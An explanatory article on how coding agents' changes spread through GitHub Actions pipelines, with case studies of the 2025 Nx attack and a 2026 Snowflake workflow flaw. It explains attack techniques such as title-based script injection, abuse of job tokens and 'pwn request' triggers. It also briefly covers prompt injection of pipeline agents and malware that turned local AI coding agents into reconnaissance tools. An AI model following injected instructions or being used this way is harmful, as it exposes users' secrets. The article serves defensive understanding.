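# How coding agents' changes spread through automated build and deployment pipelines

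## How a code change becomes a release, and where coding agents act

A pipeline is the automated sequence that builds, tests, publishes or deploys software after an event in a repository, the shared store that holds a project's code and the history of every change to it. Programmers usually call it CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. The project writes the steps down once, and a hosting service repeats them whenever the right event occurs, so nobody has to run the tests, pack the release and copy it to a server by hand. Astral, a company that makes tools for Python programmers, also uses its pipeline for security, keeping release work off developers' own machines and inside "controlled, observable environments."

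A coding agent is an AI system that reads and changes code and runs tools with little or no step-by-step direction. When an agent saves a change to a repository, the pipeline usually handles it like a human programmer's change. The next steps depend on settings that the project's maintainers (the people who run it) may have chosen years before any agent worked on the project.

Coding agents work with pipelines mostly on GitHub Actions, the pipeline service of the code-hosting company GitHub. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 7,817 changes that five coding agents made to pipeline configuration files, and 7,565 of them (96.77 percent) were in files for GitHub Actions. The sample came entirely from projects on GitHub, so GitHub's own service was bound to be the most common. Competing services such as GitLab and CircleCI work in much the same way but use different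 terms.

### One changed line, from edit to installation

Suppose the maintainer of a small open-source JavaScript library asks a coding agent to correct a spelling mistake in an error message. The agent changes one line, records the change as a commit on a branch (a parallel version of the code inside the same repository) and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before anyone merges it into the main code. Nothing in this library runs automatically until the pull request opens. The agent has used the account the maintainer gave it, and the maintainer can drop the change by closing the pull request.

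Opening a pull request, pushing a commit, and filing an issue are all events. GitHub compares each event with the project's workflow files, which are text files in the repository that specify what to run, when, and with which permissions. Projects can also start workflows by hand or on a schedule. The event that starts a workflow is its trigger. Pull requests trigger the library's test workflow, so a test run is due.

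Whether a person must approve the workflow run before it starts depends on which account opened the pull request. By default, every user with write access to a repository can trigger its workflows, according to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, so the run starts without approval if the agent works under the maintainer's own account. Pull requests from Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent, wait until a person with write access approves the run. Since June 2026, the same has been true of pull requests from the account that pipeline jobs use, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026).

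The run consists of jobs. GitHub assigns each job to a runner, the machine that executes it, which is normally a new virtual machine used only for that job. Each job is a list of steps. Some steps are short scripts, and others are "actions", reusable components often written by people outside the project. The library's test job copies the code with the corrected line, installs the other packages the library needs, and runs the tests. Testing code means executing it, which hardly matters for a spelling correction but lets anyone who can get a change tested run a program on the project's runner.

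When a job starts, GitHub also gives it a job token, a temporary credential that works only on the job's own repository. The token expires when the job ends, or after at most six hours on GitHub's own runners. Jobs may also use secrets, which are passwords, keys and tokens that the project has stored for its pipeline. A job that tests a one-word correction needs neither secrets nor write access, but it may have write access anyway. The job token still defaults to write access in repositories created before February 2023, according to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026), an essay that compares the platform's security incidents. The job acts with the project's authority, and although a maintainer can cancel the run, nobody has to review it before it starts.

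After the tests pass, the maintainer reads the changed line and merges it. The merge is a push to the main branch, an event that only accounts with write access can trigger. It starts a second workflow, which builds the package. When the maintainer marks a new version as ready, a third workflow publishes the package on npm, the public registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages.

The registry has to verify that an upload is legitimate. Many projects store a publishing credential, a secret that lets its holder release a package publicly. Others use trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from a named workflow that proves its identity, so there is no stored credential to steal. Either way, the package is published as an official release of the project, and neither method checks whether the agent's line of code is good. The maintainer can still withhold the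 release, or the project can require a second person to approve the publishing job. Some projects skip this stage and publish or deploy after every merge, so the last thing a person does is click the merge button.

Users' computers and other projects' pipelines then fetch the new version, some because a person asked for it and many because their settings accept new versions automatically. The package runs with the permissions of whoever installed it. At this stage, only the user can block it, unless the registry takes it down.

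In this example, the agent only changed a line and proposed the change. The test run, the publication and the installations were indirect consequences, meaning effects produced by later automated steps rather than by the agent's own action. These effects are welcome when the change corrects a word. A harmful line would set off the same sequence, because the pipeline responds to the event and evaluates the line only by what the tests check.

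### Why some triggers carry more power than others

The maintainer in the example had given the agent an account. A public repository also receives proposals from strangers, who make their own copy of the code (a fork), change it, and send the change back as a pull request. If the pipeline tested that code on a machine that held the project's secrets, a stranger could write code that collects those secrets.

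GitHub's ordinary trigger for proposals, `pull_request`, deals with this by limiting what the run can do. GitHub uses the workflow file from the proposal itself, so the stranger can rewrite even the instructions for the run. But a run on a fork's proposal gets a read-only job token and no other secrets, as GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains. A maintainer may also have to approve the run, and GitHub deletes it if nobody does so for more than 30 days, according to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*.

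These limits depend on where the branch is stored, not on whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions*, a guide the Apache Software Foundation keeps for its Hadoop project, also describes them as applying to forks. An agent that pushes its branch to the project's own repository, as the one in the example did, is not treated as an outsider, and the runs it starts can receive secrets.

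A read-only job cannot label a stranger's pull request or comment on it. GitHub (2021) gave this as the reason for adding another trigger, `pull_request_target`, which responds to the same events but runs with the authority of the target repository, including its token and secrets. This is tolerable because GitHub takes the workflow file from the repository's default branch, usually the main one, which the stranger cannot alter. The workflow runs no code from the pull request unless it is written to do so.

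Workflow authors may still want to test outsiders' code against a private package registry that requires a password, so they write a workflow that fetches and builds the proposed code with access to the project's secrets. Fetching the code is harmless on its own, but if the next step executes anything from the fetched files, the stranger's code runs with the project's token and secrets. Programmers call this a "pwn request", and GitHub names it as the root cause of multiple supply-chain compromises. It is a form of pipeline poisoning, which means making a pipeline run code or use inputs that its owners did not intend.

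A workflow can also be exploited without fetching any code, if it pastes text that a stranger wrote, such as a pull request's title, into a script. At Nx, a widely used build tool, a workflow that checked titles led to malicious releases in August 2025. Triggers other than `pull_request_target` carry the same kind of risk. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) reports that two security developers at the Python Software Foundation warned in November 2026 that several triggers let outsiders start runs that may have access to the project's secrets.

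| Trigger | Who can set it off in a public repository | Workflow file that runs | Authority of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `push` | Accounts with write access | The one in the pushed commit | The repository's token and secrets |
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone, sometimes after a maintainer's approval | The one in the proposal | Read-only token, no other secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone, where the project allows the trigger | The one on the default branch | The repository's token and secrets |
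| `issue_comment` | Anyone who can comment | The one on the default branch | The repository's token and secrets |

GitHub tightened the rules for `pull_request_target` repeatedly between late 2025 and late 2026. The first change, effective December 8, 2025, was announced in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). GitHub now always takes the workflow file from the default branch. Previously, it used the file from the pull request's target branch, which the person opening the pull request chooses. A project could therefore fix a dangerous workflow on its main branch and still be exposed through a forgotten copy on an old branch.

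The same update changed a check on environments, which are named deployment targets such as "production" that can have their own secrets and list of permitted branches. GitHub used to compare that list with the branch the proposal came from, which an outsider controls. It now compares the list with the code reference that is executing.

In June 2026, GitHub changed the component that most workflows use to fetch code. Since version 7, it refuses to fetch a fork's proposed code in a `pull_request_target` run unless the workflow's author sets an option with "unsafe" in its name (GitHub, 2026). GitHub was to extend the refusal to all supported older versions on July 16. However, some workflows had pinned the component, which means they referred to it by an exact, unchangeable identifier instead of a movable name or version tag. Pinning normally protects a project from unwelcome changes, but here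 it meant that workflows kept the permissive behavior until somebody upgraded them. GitHub also notes that the refusal does not cover code that a workflow fetches by other means, or runs that start from a comment.

The largest change is that GitHub was to start blocking the `pull_request_target` trigger by default in all public repositories on December 2, a month later than first planned, except where a project's policy explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). GitHub scheduled two trfial blocks of two hours each, on November 9 and 16, to show maintainers what would break. The rule doesn't cover private or internal repositories, or GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines.

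As recently as April 2026, *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* predicted that none of the platform's recurring weak points would go away. That now looks too pessimistic for this trigger in public repositories, but it still looks about right for comment triggers and for the many projects that will exempt themselves.

### Four routes from an agent to a pipeline

The spelling correction started a run in the most common way, through an agent's commit or pull request. Whether a run starts depends on the triggers the project has set up and the account the agent uses, not on the content of the edit.

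An agent can also change what the pipeline does by editing a workflow file or another configuration file. If a run follows the workflow file in the commit that triggered it, an account that can push a commit can change the instructions and start the run with the same push. GitHub (2026) gave this as a reason for letting administrators set rules that apply before any run begins.

In Ghaleb's data, only 7,817 of the agents' 711,923 file changes, about 1.1 percent, touched pipeline configuration. (The abstract's figure of 3.25 percent covers all files in YAML, a format used for workflow files and many other settings files.) These changes appeared in 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests, or about 7 percent. Maintainers merged 68 percent of those pull requests, compared with 72 percent of the rest.

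Runs succeeded 75.6 percent of the time when the agent had changed the configuration and 74.9 percent when it had not, and Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code. That conclusion is fair for builds, but the success rates are not evidence about security, since a workflow with far too many permissions passes its tests as easily as one with properly limited permissions. The count leaves out build scripts and lists of dependencies, which also determine what a runner executes.

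On the third route, the agent is a step inside the pipeline. GitHub released a system for this, GitHub Agentic Workflows, for general use on October 28, 2026. A developer writes a file whose top part sets the trigger, permissions and tools, and whose body gives the agent's instructions in plain English. A compiler then turns the file into a normal workflow. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues found 4,533 of these compiled workflows in 1,528 repositories (*Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, 2026).

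Their main example is the repository of the .NET runtime, Microsoft's platform for running programs. Every 12 hours, an agent there investigates failed test runs and files issues about them. A second agent reads those issues and submits attempted fixes as draft pull requests. Once a day, a third agent reviews the work of the other two, along with the maintainers' comments, and proposes changes to the agents' instructions. People review those changes before they take effect.

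An agent in this position may hold a job token while it reads text from strangers. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was supposed to treat only as data. In 2025–2026, Cline, a maker of coding tools, used an agent to sort issues and later had a publishing credential stolen.

On GitHub, events that a job causes using its job token don't start new workflow runs, which prevents runs from triggering each other endlessly. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* lists the exceptions: a job can still start another workflow by calling it explicitly, and a pull request that the job opens or updates creates runs that wait for a person's approval.

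Before June 2026, such a pull request triggered no workflow runs, and maintainers sometimes merged untested changes by accident. *Triggering CI*, part of GitHub's manual for Agentic Workflows, offers a workaround. The project stores a personal access token, a credential for acting in a person's name, and uses it to open the agent's pull requests. The tests then run without the approval step, but so does every other workflow with the same trigger.

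The remaining route bypasses the pipeline. An agent may hold credentials that let it act on production directly, such as a cloud account key, a database password or a deployment tool's token. If it uses them to delete a database, its own action directly causes the loss, and no reviewer sees a proposal first. *CI/CD integration and deployment*, a lesson in a training course from the AI company Anthropic, recommends a separate credential for each environment. In its example, the job that deploys to the rehearsal system holds a token for that system only, so the production server rejects the token whatever the agent attempts.

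The routes can combine, because an agent that runs inside a pipeline can open a pull request that changes a workflow. The daily reviewer in the .NET repository already does something close to this when it proposes new instructions for other agents.

### Six positions for a gate

A gate is a point where a change cannot proceed until a person or an enforced rule allows it. A gate can sit in six places between an agent's edit and a user's computer.

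1. Before a run starts. Administrators can set rules on who may trigger workflows and which events count. In its security roadmap, GitHub (2026) gave the example of letting only maintainers start a deployment by hand, and named Copilot among the automated accounts that such rules can cover. GitHub also holds runs that it finds suspicious until the repository's owners approve them, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*.

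2. At merge. Branch protection, a setting that forbids direct changes to the main branch, forces everything an agent writes into a pull request that somebody can refuse. This is the check most people think of first. It comes late, though, because the pipeline has usually executed the proposed code by the time a reviewer opens it.

3. In what a job may reach. A project can cut the job token down to reading, withhold secrets and restrict the runner's network access. Anthropic advises that agent jobs hold no production credentials by default. None of this keeps bad code from running, but it leaves the code with less to steal or break.

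4. Between jobs that share files or caches. A cache is a store of files, such as downloaded packages, that later runs reuse to save time. Until June 2026 a run that an outsider had started could write to the cache of the default branch, and a trusted run could later load the planted files while it held production secrets. GitHub now gives such runs read-only access, as it announced in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). A workflow's author can still switch writing back on. Files that one workflow passes to another need the same suspicion, since their contents may come from a fork.

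5. At publication or deployment. A project can require named reviewers to approve any job that targets a protected environment. Originally a reviewer could start a run and then approve it too. GitHub (2023) added an option to forbid this, and the option matters more once an agent works under a maintainer's account, because without it the account that started the release can also wave it through. In Anthropic's example a production release needs the release manager's authorization, and the system denies the release if the checking program itself fails to run.

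6. At the user's installation. Users can pin the versions they depend on, or wait before they accept new ones. Pipelines are users as well, since they load other people's actions on every run. A version tag can move after a maintainer has reviewed it, so that the next run executes different code with no change in the maintainer's own repository. In October 2026 GitHub (2026) introduced lockfiles, which record the exact commit behind each tag, and administrators can make them compulsory, as GitHub (2026) announced two weeks later. A lockfile preserves whatever the project locked, so a maintainer who locks a malicious version will go on running it.

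The agent's spelling correction passes through most of these positions on its way to a user, whether or not the project has put a gate at each one. But an agent with a production credential can change production directly, without starting a run or merging anything. Only a limit on what the credential can reach, or an approval step in the production system itself, could stop it.

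## Nx, August 2025: a workflow that checked titles led to malicious releases

Nx is an open-source build tool for JavaScript projects that programmers install about six million times a week. On August 26, 2025, an attacker published malicious versions on npm, using a publishing credential taken from Nx's pipeline. The attacker got in through a workflow file that Nx had merged five days earlier, which was meant only to check the wording of pull request titles. A coding agent may have written that file.

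Most of the facts come from Nx itself. Its security advisory, republished by CIRCL (Luxembourg's computer incident response center), includes a timeline to the minute. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), published on the company's blog ten days after the attack, is a shorter account.

### How a job without secrets reached one that had them

Nx expects pull request titles to follow a fixed format. The new workflow ran whenever anyone opened or changed a pull request, and it printed the title it was checking. GitHub inserts the title into the workflow's script before passing the script to the shell, the program that runs the commands. Nothing in the resulting text separates the title from Nx's own commands, so the shell executes any part of the title that has the form of a command. The usual fix is to pass the title in a variable, whose contents the shell treats as data.

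The Nx team understood this flaw once they heard of it, but they didn't see what harm it could do because, according to the advisory, the title check "did not have access to any secrets". The job did have a job token, which was enough to do harm even without secrets.

The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, so even a stranger's pull request ran it with the repository's permissions. The repository also still had GitHub's old default, which gave job tokens write access. Finally, the team could start the publishing workflow manually, which it did to publish from pull requests. Strumpflohner calls this last condition essential to the attack, because a program holding a job token with write access can start such a workflow through GitHub's API.

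The attacker used a pull request title to steal the job token from the workflow that checked titles. The attacker then used the token to put an altered script on a branch of Nx's repository and start the publishing workflow against that branch. The publishing workflow had the npm credential it needed to publish packages, and the altered script sent that credential to an outside address. The attacker then deleted branches and workflow runs to hide evidence of the attack.

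Nx had tried to limit use of its publishing workflow to its own team by making the workflow's secrets available only to runs in Nx's own repository, not in forks. But anyone with a write token could start a run in that repository. To know what a job can do, one therefore has to list its own secrets, the workflows its token can start, and the secrets those workflows hold. In this case, a line in the title check's workflow file limiting its token to read access would have prevented anyone from using that token to start the publishing workflow.

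### Five days in August

The first warning was a public post on X by security researcher Adnan Khan, who said the new workflow let outsiders inject commands, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. The times below are US Eastern, as in the advisory.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| August 21, 4:31 PM | Nx merges the title-checking workflow |
| August 21, 10:48 PM | Khan posts his warning |
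| August 22, 3:17 PM | The Nx team notices the post |
| August 22, 3:45 PM | The team removes the workflow from the main branch |
| August 22, 3:52 PM | The team switches on a code scanner, which finds nothing critical |
| August 24, 5:04 PM | The attacker opens the pull request with the malicious title |
| August 24, 5:11 PM | Someone deletes the record of a publishing run |
| August 26, 6:32 PM | The first malicious releases appear on npm |
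| August 26, 8:30 PM | A user reports them in a GitHub issue |
| August 26, 9:58 PM | A team member sees the issue |
| August 26, 10:44 PM | npm removes the malicious versions of Nx |
| August 27, 2:50 PM | The team reproduces the attack |

The team took only 28 minutes to get from Khan's post to the removal, but the post had been up for more than 16 hours by then. Nx published instructions for reporting vulnerabilities privately only after the attack. It's unclear whether the attacker had read the post.

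Nobody at Nx noticed the theft on August 24, and the attacker held the credential for two days before using it. In just over two hours on August 26, the attacker released eight malicious versions of the main package, along with versions of seven companion packages. npm removed the first of them after a little over four hours, but two of the companions stayed up until 6:20 the next morning. The Nx team found the earlier runs in GitHub's audit logs only on August 27, after somebody pointed them to the malicious commit.

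### Why the revert did not remove the workflow

The team removed the workflow with a revert, a new commit that undoes an earlier one. Each branch of a repository has its own copy of every file, including workflow files, so reverting the workflow on one branch left it in place on any other branch that already had it.

A mistake in ordinary code on an abandoned branch does nothing until somebody builds from that branch, but an event can make GitHub run a workflow file directly from it. In August 2025, `pull_request_target` still took the workflow file from the pull request's target branch. GitHub Security Lab pointed out that Nx's workflow file also had no filter restricting it to particular branches. An outsider could therefore open a pull request against an old branch and run the title check that Nx had deleted from the main branch.

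Nx had to reconstruct this step because the attacker's pull request no longer existed. The team reproduced the attack, confirming that outdated branches were the remaining way in, and updated them at 3:14 PM on August 27 to remove the file. Nx had already tightened its publishing rules when GitHub Security Lab reported two branches that still had the dangerous workflow, one for an older release series and one for the website.

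GitHub closed the gap in December 2025 by changing this trigger. In announcing the change, it acknowledged that attackers had exploited outdated workflows whose owners thought they had fixed them. Under the new rule, Nx's revert would have worked, although the title check would still have been open to attack for the 23 hours before the revert. The newer protection in GitHub's code-fetching component would not have helped, because the attacker got in through a title and did not need the title check to fetch any code.

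### What the other safeguards covered

Branch protection prevented the title check's token from writing to the main branch and other important branches, as the advisory notes. However, the attacker did not need to write there, because the publishing workflow could run against a new, unprotected branch. Restricting the publishing credential to runs from the main branch would have addressed this attack more directly.

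Every maintainer also had to log in with two-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. But npm did not require a second factor for publishing Nx's packages, so the attacker needed only the stolen token and never logged in as a maintainer.

Recent versions of Nx came with provenance records, which are signed statements of the source code and pipeline run that produced a package. The malicious versions had none, but npm accepted them anyway, and users' computers installed them without checking for the records. According to the advisory's timeline, users reported the attack first, although Strumpflohner writes that Nx detected it because the records were missing. Their absence mainly helped the investigation, because the team could tell from it that the packages had not come from its pipeline.

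The attacker could probably have avoided leaving that clue. According to the advisory, the hijacked publishing workflow leaked the credential but published nothing. If the attacker had used the workflow to publish, the packages might well have had valid records naming Nx's own repository. Those records would have pointed to the malicious commit, but a user would have had to look at the commit to see that anything was wrong.

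The code scanner was CodeQL, a GitHub product that searches code for known kinds of vulnerability and can examine workflow files. Nx turned it on seven minutes after the revert, when the vulnerable file was no longer on the main branch. The scan found nothing, which seemed to confirm that the problem was over. The advisory says CodeQL should catch similar flaws in future pull requests before anyone merges them. That may be right, in which case turning it on a day earlier might have caught the flaw in the title check before the merge.

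### What the stolen credential led to

When installed, the malicious packages ran a script that collected passwords, keys and tokens from the computer and posted them to a new public repository on the victim's own GitHub account. Some victims had no projects that used Nx. Nx Console, the company's extension for the VS Code editor, installed the latest version of Nx just to check its version number, so opening the editor during those four hours was enough to run the script.

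A second wave started on the evening of August 28 and lasted about 48 hours, according to Safety. The attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to rename victims' private repositories and make them public. The security companies Wiz (*s1ngularity's Aftermath*) and GitGuardian (2025) counted the damage of both waves.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First wave: where secrets leaked | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories |
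| First wave: distinct secrets | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Second wave: private repositories made public | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

Wiz gives its figures as minimums, so the higher count for the second wave doesn't contradict them. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in the repositories exposed in that wave, and 11,168 were still valid. Wiz traced the repositories to at least 480 accounts, about two-thirds of which belonged to organizations. One organization had more than 700 repositories exposed. A third, smaller wave began on August 31. In it, attackers used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single organization.

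The second wave was possible because the stolen tokens still worked. GitHub had taken down the public repositories containing the leaked secrets on August 27, but this did not revoke the tokens. Wiz found that almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than 24 hours later, and almost 80 percent on the evening of August 29. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, which left about 5 percent valid. Many companies did not know they were affected, because the leaks appeared in their employees' personal accounts, outside the companies' own logs. Wiz contacted over 50 major organizations, and most had not heard of their exposure from anyone else.

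The malware also looked on victims' machines for three AI coding agents that run in a terminal (Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q) and tried to get them to list files that might contain something valuable. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) describes this as probably one of the first documented cases of malware using such tools for reconnaissance.

Using AI tools to search for files did not work very well. According to GitGuardian, the malware tried this on 366 systems and got the list of files from only 95. Wiz found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests and that Gemini's default restriction to its working folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches. It also found that many of the other searches turned up only harmless files belonging to Nx. The 20,000 or so files leaked through these searches contained fewer than 100 valid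 secrets. Most of the stolen credentials came from the script's ordinary code, which needed no AI, so the attack would have been nearly as damaging without the AI searches.

### What Nx changed

According to Strumpflohner, the "one critical mistake" was that anyone who gained access to the Nx repository could publish to npm. To address this, Nx switched all its packages to trusted publishing, removed the npm tokens from its pipeline and set npm to reject releases made with tokens. A person must now also approve each release with a second authentication factor.

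The approval step matters because, under trusted publishing alone, the registry would still have accepted packages from the publishing workflow. The attacker had found a way to start that workflow with an altered script, so an attacker in the same position might have released packages through it directly. Now somebody at Nx has to agree to a release, and an unexpected request at 6:32 in the evening would at least raise questions.

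Nx also replaced its stored secrets and began requiring approval for pipeline runs from all outside contributors, not only new ones. Nx Console stopped installing Nx to look up Nx's version, and Nx added provenance checks to its own tools for when they run the latest release.

After these repairs, attackers could still reach Nx's users in other ways. On May 18, 2026, a malicious version of Nx Console was available for 39 minutes. *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026) traced it to one contributor's computer, which a week earlier had installed a malicious package from TanStack, another JavaScript project.

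### What the agent wrote and what people approved

The evidence that an agent wrote the title check comes from outside Nx; neither the advisory nor Strumpflohner mentions an agent. *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, a blog post by a programmer who works on pipelines, reports that the pull request carried the label "Generated with Claude Code". On September 1, 2025, Snyk added a note to its article saying that the contribution "is estimated to have been generated by Claude Code". Snyk gave no basis for the estimate and may have seen the same label. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c*, a copy of the advisory that keeps its links, identifies the pull request as number 32458 in Nx's repository.

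The claim is specific and probably true, but a label like this shows only that somebody used the tool for the pull request. We can't tell from it how much of the file the agent wrote, what its instructions were, or whether a person had asked for that particular trigger.

If the agent wrote the whole file, it chose a trigger that GitHub's documentation warns about and made the well-known mistake of inserting a stranger's text into a script. The attack required both errors. The agent was not responsible for the write access that job tokens had by default, the option to start the publishing workflow manually, or the npm token that the workflow held. People at Nx had set these up or left them unchanged, and the settings and token had done no harm until the title check let outsiders use them.

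People also merged the file. According to Strumpflohner, every pull request at Nx needs explicit approval from at least one owner of the code it touches, so the flaw presumably got past at least one human reviewer. The blog post makes the same point and adds that the reviewer may not have known about the danger. After Khan's warning, people also judged that a job without secrets couldn't expose any, and assumed that the revert had fully fixed the problem.

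The case is weak evidence that agents write dangerous workflows. The mistake existed before this pull request. In December 2024, an attacker used a similar injection flaw to publish malicious releases of Ultralytics, a Python package. A single incident can't show whether agents make the mistake more often than people do. Nx merged the change, so it would count as a success in the merge rates that Ghaleb measured.

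Projects whose agents edit workflow files should worry that review can miss a flaw like this one. A reviewer who opened this pull request saw a few lines that printed a title. Someone who knew what to look for could have spotted the trigger and the pasted title. But the publishing workflow was in a different file, and the job token's default permission was in the repository's GitHub settings, outside the code. The reviewer would have had to connect all of these to see that a title check could lead to a malicious release. Few people do that for a change this small. In June 2026, a flawed workflow edit at the data company Snowflake got past both review and scanning.

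## Snowflake, June 2026: a workflow edit that review and scanning let through

On June 18, 2026, Snowflake, which sells a cloud database, merged a maintenance edit to a workflow file in the public repository for its .NET connector. The connector lets programs on Microsoft's .NET platform query a Snowflake database. For the next five days, anyone with a GitHub account could have stolen a credential for the company's internal Jira, where its staff track tasks and bugs. The flaw got through even though nearly everything a reviewer needed to spot it was in that one file, whereas a reviewer at Nx would have had to look in three places.

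Wiz, one of the security companies that counted the damage from the Nx attack, found the flaw and described it publicly in August. It said GitHub's AI had written the unsafe lines, then withdrew most of that claim the same day.

### How the edit made issue titles dangerous

Whenever someone opened an issue on GitHub, the workflow copied it into Jira. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so many of the titles came from strangers. The old version of the workflow handled them safely by passing the title in a variable and building the Jira message with a separate tool. *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026) compares the two versions and shows that the new one inserted the title directly into the script.

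The new script contained commands to neutralize troublesome characters in the title, but they came too late because GitHub inserted the title into the script before any command ran, as it had at Nx.

The file also had a condition on when the job could run. It compared one bot's name with a property that only pull requests have, so on issues the comparison was always true and every user passed. Nagli calls this an open "security gate", which overstates the condition's importance, because a working version would have blocked only that bot. It was probably meant to keep the bot's issues out of Jira, though a hurried reviewer could have mistaken it for a security check.

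Reaching a secret took fewer steps than at Nx, where the attacker had to use one workflow's token to start another. Snowflake's job itself held the Jira credential, which it needed to create tickets. GitHub's later restrictions on `pull_request_target` would not have helped, because an issue triggered this workflow.

### What the testing agent found

Wiz's Red Agent is an AI system that looks for security flaws and tries to exploit them. On June 23 it was scanning Snowflake's repositories under the company's disclosure program on HackerOne, a service companies use to invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities. It flagged the workflow and tried a malicious issue title, which caused a syntax error. The agent worked out the cause, corrected the title and received the Jira credential within seconds.

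According to Nagli, all of this happened without human intervention, but the post isn't quite consistent on this. It credits the failed attempt to Red Agent in one passage and calls it "our first attempt" in another. Outsiders can't check how much Wiz's staff did, though the exploit worked either way.

The credential belonged to what looks like a shared quality-assurance account. It could read the Jira projects in which Snowflake tracked its engineering work, security compliance and bug bounty reports. The bug bounty reports are the most worrying because they describe ways to attack the company's systems, possibly through flaws it had not yet fixed. A job that copies issues into Jira has little need to read such reports, so the account probably had far more access than the job required. There is no evidence that customer data leaked. *The Snowflake Copilot Autofix Incident*, an article by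 Unblocked, which sells code-review tools, points out that the credential gave access to Jira and not to the platform where customers keep their data.

Snowflake restored the variable to repair the workflow on the day Wiz reported it. It did not have Nx's problem with forgotten copies on old branches, because GitHub runs issue-triggered workflows only from the default branch. Snowflake also had to replace the Jira credential, because anyone who had already taken it could still use it after the workflow was repaired. It did so on June 24, according to Poireault (2026), in *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw Advanced Security Missed*.

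Snowflake reported that it had found no evidence of unauthorized access. It said it had matched every unusual query in its audit logs to an address that Wiz had used for testing, and Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* notes that Snowflake has not published those logs or the account's Jira permissions. The finding therefore depends on the two companies' own accounts, but it is believable because a thief who had used the credential to read Jira should have left queries in the logs. No release of the connector contained the flaw, so Snowflake's users had nothing to update.

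Nagli concludes that automated discovery now takes hours and that companies need to patch faster. The case supports this only loosely, because the flaw was five days old when Red Agent found it and Wiz did not publish how long the search took. At Nx, a researcher posted a warning roughly six hours after the merge.

### The dispute over who wrote the unsafe lines

On August 17, Wiz attributed the flaw to Copilot Autofix, a GitHub tool that proposes fixes for problems GitHub's security scanner reports. Wiz's evidence was that the commit on Snowflake's main branch listed "Copilot Autofix powered by AI" as a co-author. The claim was easy to believe because GitHub's documentation, which Unblocked quotes, warns that the tool's fixes may "introduce new vulnerabilities" and that developers must review each one.

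However, that commit combined several earlier ones. Maintainers can "squash" a pull request on GitHub, merging all its commits as one, and GitHub then lists everyone who contributed to any of them as an author or co-author of the whole. According to The Next Web, Swati Khandelwal of the security news site The Hacker News read the separate commits and found that the one Copilot had co-authored changed a different file. (Unblocked, which also relies on The Hacker News, identifies it as `jira_close.yml`.) The unsafe change was in a commit dated August 25, 2025, which GitHub attributes to a named Snowflake engineer.

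After an internal review, GitHub rejected Wiz's account, The Next Web reports. GitHub said that a person wrote the unsafe code and that Copilot Autofix had no part in writing or reviewing it. Wiz updated its post at 19:57 UTC on the day of publication to say "It's unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted." In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, said that Copilot had contributed code to the pull request but had not created the vulnerable lines. The Register, a technology news site that had repeated the original claim, corrected its article and wrote that it "won't be trusting Wiz for a very long time."

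Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer, since Google owns Wiz and Microsoft owns GitHub. But the commits are public, so anyone can check the main point, and they support GitHub's account. Copilot took part in the pull request, but the commit with the flaw is under an engineer's name.

The commits don't show whether the engineer used some other AI tool. A programmer can ask a coding agent for a script, paste in the result and commit it under their own name without leaving any trace of the agent. GitHub may be able to check whether its own products were used, but it would have difficulty ruling out other companies' tools. Its statement that a human wrote the change is therefore slightly stronger than the public evidence supports, and Wiz's "unclear" is about right.

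According to The Next Web, GitHub had published guidance against this exact pattern in July 2025, a month before the engineer's commit. The malicious releases of Nx appeared one day after the commit. The change then went unmerged for almost ten months, and it did no harm during that time because the workflow could run only from the default branch. The Nx attack had made this kind of flaw notorious by the time the change was merged, but apparently nobody rechecked the old commit for it.

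### What the three checks looked at

Much less is public about the human review than about the authorship. Somebody at Snowflake merged the pull request, so at least one person with write access accepted it as a whole. No published account says who reviewed it or whether that person read the issue workflow closely. Unblocked asserts that a human reviewer approved the removal of the safe pattern, but its only evidence is the merge.

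Wiz says in its corrected post that Copilot Autofix, the AI reviewer, checked the pull request and reported no problems, while GitHub says the tool never reviewed the vulnerable contributions. The Next Web concludes that these statements can't both be true and that only GitHub has the logs that could show which is correct.

Luttwak's statement suggests a way to reconcile most of this. He said that GitHub Advanced Security, GitHub's collection of security products, scanned the vulnerable lines and missed the flaw. Autofix normally runs after the scanner has raised an alert, so if the scanner raised none about the issue workflow, Autofix would have had nothing to fix there. GitHub's denial and Luttwak's account of the scan would then both be correct, and Wiz's mistake would have been to attribute the scanner's clean result to Autofix. This seems the most likely explanation, although GitHub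 would have to publish its logs to confirm it.

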